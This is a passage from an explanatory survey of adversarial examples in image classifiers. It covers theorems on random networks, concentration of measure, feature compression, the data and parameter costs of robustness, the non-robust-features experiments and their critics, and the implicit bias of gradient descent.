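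None of this explains why the attack distance r is so small. *Feature Compression is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that almost every classifier, even the best possible one, has a gap between the sizes of the random and worst-case changes needed to change its answer. Even if the boundary were so far away that only a visible change could reach it, noise would still need to be about √d times as large as the attack.

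### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

If many small contributions add up, networks should be easier to fool on larger images. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argued this in *First-order adversarial vulnerability of neural networks and input dimension* (2019). They proved that, for many standard architectures, the l1 norm of the input gradient before training grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions. They reported that the growth persists after training, though stronger regularisation weakens it.

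The square root comes from the size of each unit's weights. To keep a weighted sum of n inputs at a normal size, people start with random weights of size about 1/√n. The absolute values of n such weights add up to about √n, so an attacker with a fixed l-infinity budget can move the output about twice as far when the image has four times as many pixels.

But a larger image doesn't have to have this effect. If we replace every pixel with four identical copies and divide each weight by four, every score stays the same, and so does the l1 norm of the weights, so perturbations with the same per-pixel budget can't change the scores any more than before. The growth comes from the usual starting weights, which shrink as 1/√n rather than 1/n, and training could in principle remove it.

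Gradient size, like the gain of a stack of layers, means little without the margin. Gao and colleagues attribute the vulnerability more to the gradient's angle than to its size. A steep score is harmless if it rises in the direction in which the classes really differ, because the margin then grows with the slope.

### Why networks with random weights have adversarial examples

Mathematicians have proved versions of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so there is no correct answer, and "adversarial example" means only that a small change to the input flips the sign of the output.

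Start with a random linear score f(x) = w·x, where each weight has variance 1/d and the input has length √d. The score is typically about 1 in size, and its gradient, w, has length about 1. The shortest change that brings the score to zero has length

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≈ 1,

where ∇f is the input gradient. So the attack is only 1/√d times as long as the input, or about 1/388 for a photograph with 150,528 inputs. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that an attacker can't do essentially better than this against a random linear score.

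The same calculation works for a nonlinear network if its gradient hardly changes over that distance. For a step u, the error of the linear prediction satisfies

|f(x + u) − f(x) − u·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ × G,

where G is the largest change in the gradient within distance ‖u‖ of x. Most of the proofs establish that the output is not much larger than 1, that the gradient is not much shorter than 1, and that G is small. A step of modest length along the gradient, or against it, then flips the sign.

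Daniely and Shacham (2020) started this line of work in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* with a slightly weaker version of the last condition. They showed that the gradient can't become short anywhere near x, although its direction may change. An attacker who keeps following the gradient in small steps will therefore succeed, but a single long step might not.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random network with one hidden layer. With a smooth activation, moving the input by one unit changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, so the network stays nearly linear until the step is about as long as the input. They add that for ReLU networks, a single direction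 that doesn't depend on the input would also work.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to more layers. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) then removed the upper limit on width. Montanari and Wu needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

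Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses an argument that doesn't involve the gradient. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input doesn't change the probabilities of the possible outputs. If the activation is odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), half of an input's rotated copies give a positive output and half give a negative one. In high dimensions, nearly every copy then lies close to one with the opposite sign. The proof doesn't show how to find a nearby input with the opposite sign, but Daniely and Mehalel later proved that one gradient step finds one with probability at least 95% if the activation is smooth.

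| Result | Type of network | Width | Depth | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | Fully connected | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Constant | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | One hidden layer | Smooth or ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | No exponential gap between the narrowest and widest layers | Constant | ReLU |
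| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Large, with no upper limit | One hidden layer, with a multi-layer version | Almost any continuous function |
| Daniely, first theorem | Convolutional first layer, then any layers | Any | Any | Odd |
| Daniely, second theorem | Convolutional | More channels than the logarithm of the input size, with no upper limit | Constant | ReLU |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Can't grow much from layer to layer | Constant | Smooth, not ReLU |

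The limits on depth matter for the stacking argument because adding random layers can eventually remove the sensitivity rather than multiply it. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network becomes almost constant if it is deep enough (at least d³ layers, each much wider still), though no one builds networks that deep. With probability at least 90%, such a network's output varies by only a small fraction over all inputs of the same length, so it has no adversarial examples among them.

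The convolutional theorems also don't apply well to colour photographs. They treat each position in an image as a long list of numbers, called channels, and Daniely's guaranteed distance shrinks only as the number of channels grows. A colour photograph has only three channels, so his general bound allows changes longer than the image itself. Daniely and Mehalel's condition that layers can't widen much also fits photograph classifiers poorly, because they typically go from three channels to dozens in the first layer.

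### Feature compression

The theorems on random weights compare the size of an attack with the length of the input. Gao and colleagues compared it with the size of attack that the best possible classifier could withstand. They argue that a network often relies on only a small part of the difference between two classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part. They call this reliance feature compression.

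In a small example, the data are the four points ±(10, 0) ± (3, 1) in the plane, and each point's label is the sign in front of (3, 1). The positive points are (13, 1) and (−7, 1), and the negative points are (7, −1) and (−13, −1). The closest points with opposite labels, such as (13, 1) and (7, −1), are 6.3 apart. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest point can therefore withstand any change shorter than half that distance, about 3.2.

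A linear classifier has to ignore the first vector, which has nothing to do with the label. The best straight boundary is the horizontal axis, and every point lies only 1 away from it. The vector (3, 1) has length 3.2, but the classifier uses only its vertical part, which has length 1. The linear classifier is therefore less than a third as robust as the nearest-point classifier.

Gao and colleagues' main theorem uses the same construction in d dimensions, with d random vectors, 2ᵈ points and a label that depends on the last vector. That vector has length about √d, but the part of it at right angles to all the others has length only about 1. A linear network of any depth that outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every point must rely on this part alone. A change of constant size can therefore make it misclassify a point, even though points with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart.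 This makes the network's robustness about 1/√d of the best possible.

They first trained small networks on such data in 12 dimensions. In nine of ten linear networks, the fraction of the last vector that the network used was within about 0.04 of the prediction. In the tenth, it was 0.78, while the prediction was 0.07. ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on similar data, were on average about a third as robust as the best classifier, according to a local estimate based on their gradients.

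The evidence from real images is weaker. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues blocked out part of the upper stroke in five images of a 7 until each looked like a 1. They took half the distance between the original and altered images as the change that the best classifier could withstand. Attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance, whereas 1/√784 would be about 4%. For ImageNet, they paired each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound, and attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance. But the nearest photograph in a collection is probably much further away than the nearest possible picture of an Afghan hound, so this comparison exaggerates how much the best classifier could withstand.

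Ziqing Lu, one of the two lead authors, told the University of Iowa (2026) that fragility is a mathematical consequence of feature compression, not just of unreliable patterns in the training data. That is true of the linear networks in the theorem, which have no other way to fit the points. A nonlinear network could draw its boundary midway between the classes, and the paper's results for nonlinear networks don't show that training prevents this. The title of a shorter version by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, is more tentative, which fits the evidence better.

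### What training can change

In a random network, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size because of how people scale the starting weights. Training pushes the scores of different classes apart, which widens the margin, but it usually also makes the gradient larger. An attack has to move the input a distance of roughly the margin divided by the size of the gradient, and we can't determine from theorems about random weights whether training raises or lowers that ratio.

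There is some evidence that networks remain vulnerable to small changes after ordinary training. Daniely and Shacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling every image to length 28. The calculation for networks with random weights predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an adversarial example within a few units.

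When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network on both adversarial and ordinary digits, its error rate under their one-step attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Bubeck and colleagues note that later work found networks trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks. The theorems guarantee that a single step will work against random networks, but these trained networks resist it, so training has evidently changed how their outputs vary near their inputs.

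Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, but they cite a 2019 study by Qin and colleagues that bears more directly on the linear explanation. Qin and colleagues trained networks to remain nearly linear around each image, and those networks became harder to fool. When a network is nearly linear, one step is enough to estimate the distance to the boundary, and training can then push the boundary further out.

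## Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

According to several theorems, no training method can push a classifier's decision boundary very far from the data for certain kinds of high-dimensional data. These theorems apply to every possible classifier because they don't depend on layers, gradients or linearity. They rely on a geometric fact called concentration of measure.

### Concentration of measure

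If we pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, its height above the equator is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In n dimensions, the squares of the point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.

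If we paint the southern half of the sphere red, then in three dimensions 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of something red. In 500 dimensions, about 99% is. Scattering the same amount of red over the sphere can't lower these percentages, because of the isoperimetric inequality. It says that of all regions covering a given share of the sphere, a round cap, such as the southern half, has the least surface close to it.

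Much smaller regions are also close to almost every point. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only 0.10 above the equator. Nearly all points are near the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from the cap. If the red region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within roughly 0.1 of a typical point, wherever its errors lie.

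### Rare errors that are close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper better known as "Adversarial Spheres", tested this on neural networks. The task was to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around the same centre. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

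Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Reducing the error rate helps only slowly. At one error in 10 million, the limit is still just 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it while keeping every altered point on the inner sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Across 60 networks of three designs, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the maximum the error rate allowed.

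One of the three designs shows how a network can be almost perfect on random points and still easy to attack. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right everywhere if every α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than about one in 10¹¹. For a random point, the sum has 500 terms of similar size, and the mistakes average out. An attacker moves the point towards an axis with a coefficient above 1 until that term dominates.

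When the same network trained on a stream of fresh points, it got all 500 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples. So on the two spheres, adversarial examples are unavoidable only for a classifier that makes some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates such results from the few that apply even to a classifier with no ordinary test errors.

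### From spheres to images

Images don't lie on a sphere. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for the cube. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

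1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this formula, but the length of a typical image grows as √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the image as n increases. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for more than 99.9% of its images. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is an RMS change of 0.018, or less than five brightness steps.

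But real classes aren't spread evenly, and U can be enormous. Suppose that in one class each value can vary over only half its range. The class then fits into a fraction 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. If U equals 2³⁰⁷², the theorem gives no guarantee for ε below about 18.4, an RMS change of a third of the full brightness range. Photographs are probably far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

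The theorem is also weak for the most common kind of budget, which is measured in the l-infinity norm. The formula stays the same, and for a budget of 8/255 the guaranteed probability is below zero even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that a better proof wouldn't improve the bound much, because some regions of the cube have about as few nearby points in this norm as the formula allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether the number of dimensions is to blame. Enlarging images by copying pixels doesn't have to make a linear classifier easier to fool, and it doesn't tighten the limit for classifiers in general. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a b × b block, the unavoidable l2 limit and the image's l2 norm both become exactly b times as large. Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which must be a failure of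 training. Networks for CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to fool than networks for 56 × 56 digits, with or without adversarial training, although the images have almost the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which makes U smaller.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided densities by assuming that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random normal numbers into an image. Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes within distance r is at least

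1 − √(π/2) e^(−r²/(2L²)).

At r = 2L, this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length is about √d, the same as the random list's, then 2L is small by comparison whenever d is large and the generator is smooth. The theorem also implies that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of these changes, which is one possible explanation for why attacks transfer.

Each change in this theorem turns one generated image into another, and some may turn a real 3 into a real 8. The theorem also covers human vision, since a person sorting images into classes is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, then natural images don't come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs.

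With an actual generator, the theorem's limit on robustness was far above what the tested networks achieved. For images like those in CIFAR-10 and a generator with d = 100, the theorem implies that a quarter of images change label within 10% of the typical image length. An ordinary network needed a change of only 0.02% of that length, and an adversarially trained one 0.2%. So the theorem does not rule out a classifier 500 times as robust as the ordinary network and 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

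### Testing the premise on real datasets

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a region containing 1% of the digits whose average l2 distance from a digit was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so a network with that error rate could in principle have errors about five times as far away.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this comparison into a general method. For an error rate α and a budget ε, they looked for the region that contains at least a share α of the images and has the fewest images within ε of it. If most images were within ε of even this region, every classifier with that error rate would be easy to fool. Because searching all regions is impossible, they searched regions built from simple shapes, such as everything outside a set of boxes,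 and proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of images and shapes grow together. In most settings, far fewer images were within ε of the best region they found than were within ε of an error made by the most robust networks of the time.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found still better regions. For CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the share of images at risk fell from the earlier estimate of 18.1% to 6.3%, barely more than the error rate without any attack. Concentration of measure therefore explains almost none of the vulnerability on this dataset. The result doesn't provide a robust classifier, though, because a learning method may be unable to confine its errors to the region the search found. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit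 has to account for the labels, which this search ignores.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made a simpler measurement. They computed the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, leaving aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
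|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In the datasets that Yang and colleagues studied, the classes are more than 2r apart, where r is the largest perturbation allowed. Consider a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Perturbing an example by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle on these datasets.

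On the CIFAR-10 training set, some adversarial examples become unavoidable at a perturbation budget of 0.106. The closest pair of images with different labels is 0.212 apart, so an attacker with that budget can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier can be right about both. This budget is more than three times the usual one.

The classifier in this proof requires every possible image of each class. With only a training set, the training image nearest to a new cat photo in pixel distance may well be a dog. A larger collection could also contain closer pairs from different classes. And the l-infinity distance between two photographs is large if they differ strongly at even one pixel, so it's unsurprising that image datasets pass this test. Yang and colleagues show that a robust classifier probably exists for these budgets, but they don't show that anyone can learn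 it from the available images.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) links the existence of robust classifiers to data concentrated in small regions of the input space. Despite the similar name, this is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which puts nearly every point close to any sizeable region. Data packed into tiny, well-separated regions leave room for a boundary between those regions. Such data have a huge U in the theorem about the cube, so the theorem no longer guarantees adversarial examples.

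Low-dimensional data can also make a classifier vulnerable, however. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, so d − k directions lead off the surface. A classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it, because ordinary training data contain no examples there. These adversarial examples are avoidable, since a decision boundary midway between the surfaces would remove them.

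But the best boundary depends on the norm. For the two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best l2 boundary is 0.15 from both. The best l-infinity boundary comes within an l2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. A classifier that is as robust as possible in one norm can therefore be easy to fool in another.

### The cost in data

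Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it can take many more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise,

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each about 1 in size, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ = c d^(1/4) in each coordinate. Individual coordinates are nearly useless when d is large, but together they identify the label well. If the constant c is small enough, a single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error, simply by using yx as the weights.

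With n examples, the natural choice is to average yx over all of them. Each weight then equals the true value plus an error of about σ/√n. These errors have random signs, so they largely cancel when the classifier meets an ordinary input, and the correct label wins by about d. An attacker with an l-infinity budget ε, however, can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and absolute values don't cancel. When n is small, this is roughly

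ε × d × σ/√n.

To keep it below d, n must exceed about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. With enough examples, the errors become negligible and the weights are close to θ, which is robust.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method has an expected error rate of almost 50% under attack, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed perturbation budget ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as √d, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the bound also includes an unknown constant factor.

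The gap depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so it can again learn from one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network made it almost as robust as the best methods of the time against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

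Photographs have no such shortcut, and experiments show that classifying them robustly takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on worst-case perturbations of CIFAR-10 images until it classified the perturbed training images almost perfectly. Its accuracy on test images was 87% without perturbations but only 47% with them. The network could represent a robust rule for the training images, but the robustness didn't carry over to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

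### The cost in parameters

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take about d times as many. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels better than the true relationship between inputs and labels does, by a margin τ in average squared error. Interpolation is the extreme case, because it reproduces the noise exactly. If the inputs have length about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the model's Lipschitz constant is at least

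τ √(nd/p).

The proof uses concentration of measure again. To fit noise, a function has to rise and fall with it across the training points. But when the data are concentrated, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L typically stay within about L/√d of their average. The probability that it matches the noise well enough by chance is at most about e^(−τ²nd/L²), again ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them can fit the noise only if p is at least about τ²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

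CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If we set τ = 1 for simplicity, a model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and one with a million parameters would need at least about 12. The law's lower bound doesn't fall to 1 until the model has about 154 million parameters.

These numbers show how the bound scales, but nobody has proved them for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divides the bound by 512 and lowers it further by a logarithmic factor. The guaranteed value for a million parameters is then below 0.03, far too small to matter. Constants in proofs like this are usually pessimistic, but the law still doesn't provide a recommended network size.

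The law also applies only under certain assumptions. The labels must contain noise and the model must fit some of it, so the law doesn't cover a network whose training stops early enough. The inputs must also be concentrated in all d dimensions, which is doubtful for photographs. The factor of d, which makes the law so striking, comes entirely from this concentration assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption for inputs in a bounded region and obtains a bound of √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p). For a model with a million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, this lowers the bound from 12 to 0.2.

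Peter's theorem keeps the factor d under a weaker concentration assumption that allows more extreme inputs, but only if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models the guaranteed bound falls faster, and Peter constructs data for which this loss actually occurs.

Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. Shmalo's proof allows weights of any size, while the original law limits them. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues in which one family of models stayed fragile at every size, while another became robust at about nd parameters.

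### The cost in computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argued in 2018 that there may be no fast way to find a robust classifier even when there is enough data to identify one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the theorem informally: for some learning tasks, an efficient method can find an accurate classifier, and the data are sufficient to determine a robust one, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find the robust one. A statistical-query algorithm uses only approximate averages over the data, such as the average of a loss or a gradient, and has no access to individual examples. Many standard training methods can work this way.

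The theorem proves that such tasks exist by constructing them. It doesn't show that recognising photographs is one of them, or rule out methods that make cleverer use of individual examples.

### Which limits apply to photographs?

At the usual perturbation budgets, the evidence is against the claim that geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable in natural images. Zhao also thinks high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The exceptions are large budgets, at which images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image, and demands for the best possible robustness in several norms at once.

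Of the three requirements, the need for more data has the strongest experimental support, since networks can become robust on their training images but not on new ones. The parameter law may apply to networks that fit noisy labels, but the relevant d for photographs is probably much smaller than the number of pixels, and nobody knows its value. It is also not known whether computation is an obstacle for photographs. People can recognise a photograph after a change too small to see, so a robust way of classifying photographs exists, but that doesn't tell us how many examples or how much computation a network would need to learn one.

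## Does the fragility come from the data or from the training

If a robust way of classifying photographs exists, something keeps ordinary training from finding it. The cause might be the data, because images may contain patterns that predict the label well but are easy to reverse, and training that optimizes only for accuracy will use them. Or the cause might be the training method, which may produce a fragile network even when the same data would support a robust one.

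### Many weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a small model in which the fragility comes entirely from the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so its sign is slightly more likely than not to match the label. If η = 3/√d and d is 10,000, then η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

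Averaging the weak features leaves the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this example, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature and move the mean from ηy to −ηy. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

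The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. But here the weak features really do predict the label, so the classifier's weights are not a mistake. More data wouldn't help, unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' model, where the fragility came from sampling error.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with error rate δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. When an attacked +1 example has a strong feature of +1, its weak features look exactly like those of a −1 example, so it can't be distinguished from an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. Such cases make up 5% of ordinary −1 examples. A classifier with a 1% error rate in each class can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it must label at least four fifths of them −1. It labels the attacked examples −1 at the same rate, so its accuracy under attack is at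 most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If it were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that image datasets are closer to that case, since their classes lie several perturbation budgets apart. So the model probably doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs, but it does show why training for accuracy alone gives a classifier no incentive to ignore weak features. Tsipras and colleagues found roughly this behavior in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features that barely correlate with the label, and training on only the better-correlated features produced a more robust but less accurate classifier.

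### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such clues in real images. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing the inputs within the budget.

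Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the idea indirectly. The researchers trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, then picked a wrong target class for each training image and changed the image slightly until the network put it in that class. The change had an l2 norm of at most 0.5, which is an RMS change of about two brightness steps. They then relabeled each image with its target class, so a picture of a dog that the network took for a cat was labeled a cat. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

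In one version they chose the targets at random from all the classes, and in another they always moved to the next class on the list. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
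| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Almost all the labels in the new training sets look wrong to a person, yet networks trained only on these sets learned to classify ordinary photographs. The last row is the strongest evidence, because when the target is the next class, every picture that looks like a dog has the same wrong label. A network that had learned what dogs look like would therefore mislabel ordinary dogs and score close to zero, but the CIFAR-10 network scored 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues compared its answers with labels shifted by one class, it scored only 16.2%.

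A control experiment gave the opposite result. The next-class set was rebuilt with perturbations chosen by an adversarially trained network, which has trained on worst-case perturbed images and relies less on fragile patterns. The new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the correct ones.

The Restricted ImageNet figures warrant more caution because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up the dataset's nine classes are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%.

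Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% under attack with an l2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% accuracy, and 4.5% under the same attack. When the images were rebuilt using a standard network instead, accuracy was 87.7%, and 0.8% under attack. Changing only the training data therefore raised ordinary training's accuracy under attack roughly tenfold. But this required an adversarially trained network to rebuild the images, and that network scored 82.5% under the same attack, so much of its robustness didn't carry over.

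### What the critics found

In one of a set of replies published by the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh asked whether the perturbations might carry faint traces of the target class's visible, robust features. He found that such leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment. The control results also suggest leakage, since perturbations from an adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy with random targets, well above the 10% expected from guessing. But leakage can't easily explain the next-class result, where the visible features consistently indicate the wrong class.

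Preetum Nakkiran built a counterexample using perturbations that fool one network and, by design, don't transfer to others. A new network trained on images with these perturbations didn't learn to classify ordinary images. So some adversarial examples are just mistakes of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these network-specific examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

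Other contributors thought the finding was less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Researchers studying distribution shift already knew that models can rely on superficial patterns, and networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using images filtered to keep only fine detail, which look plain grey to people.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are generally useful. They all came from networks trained on labels, so they may be useful shortcuts for that kind of training rather than properties of the images that are useful for any learning method.

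These objections don't overturn the main result that many ordinary adversarial perturbations contain information about the target class that generalizes to new images. The experiments don't show why networks rely on that information when more robust information is available in the same images.

### Training that passes over a robust network

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by making all its weights larger. The weights then grow without limit, but their proportions settle down. For two-layer ReLU networks and the usual classification losses, earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where. The proportions approach a candidate solution of the problem

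make ‖θ‖² as small as possible, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of all the weights. "Candidate" means that the point satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a minimum, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. Nobody asks for small weights. The preference comes from gradient descent itself, and researchers call it an implicit bias.

For a linear classifier, this bias helps, because small weights with scores of at least 1 put the boundary far from the data. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed that in a network with one hidden layer, the same bias can put the boundary close to the data.

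Their simplest example has d training points, each of length √d and each along a different axis, half of them positive and half negative. One network gives every point xⱼ its own hidden unit, which computes

ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1).

The unit outputs 1 at its own point. At every other point the sum inside is −1, so the unit is off and stays off until the input has moved a distance of √d/2. A second network drops the constant and halves the weights, so each unit computes

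ReLU(xⱼ·x/d).

This unit also outputs 1 at its own point and 0 at the others. The two networks give identical scores on the training data, but the second has smaller weights, which the bias favours.

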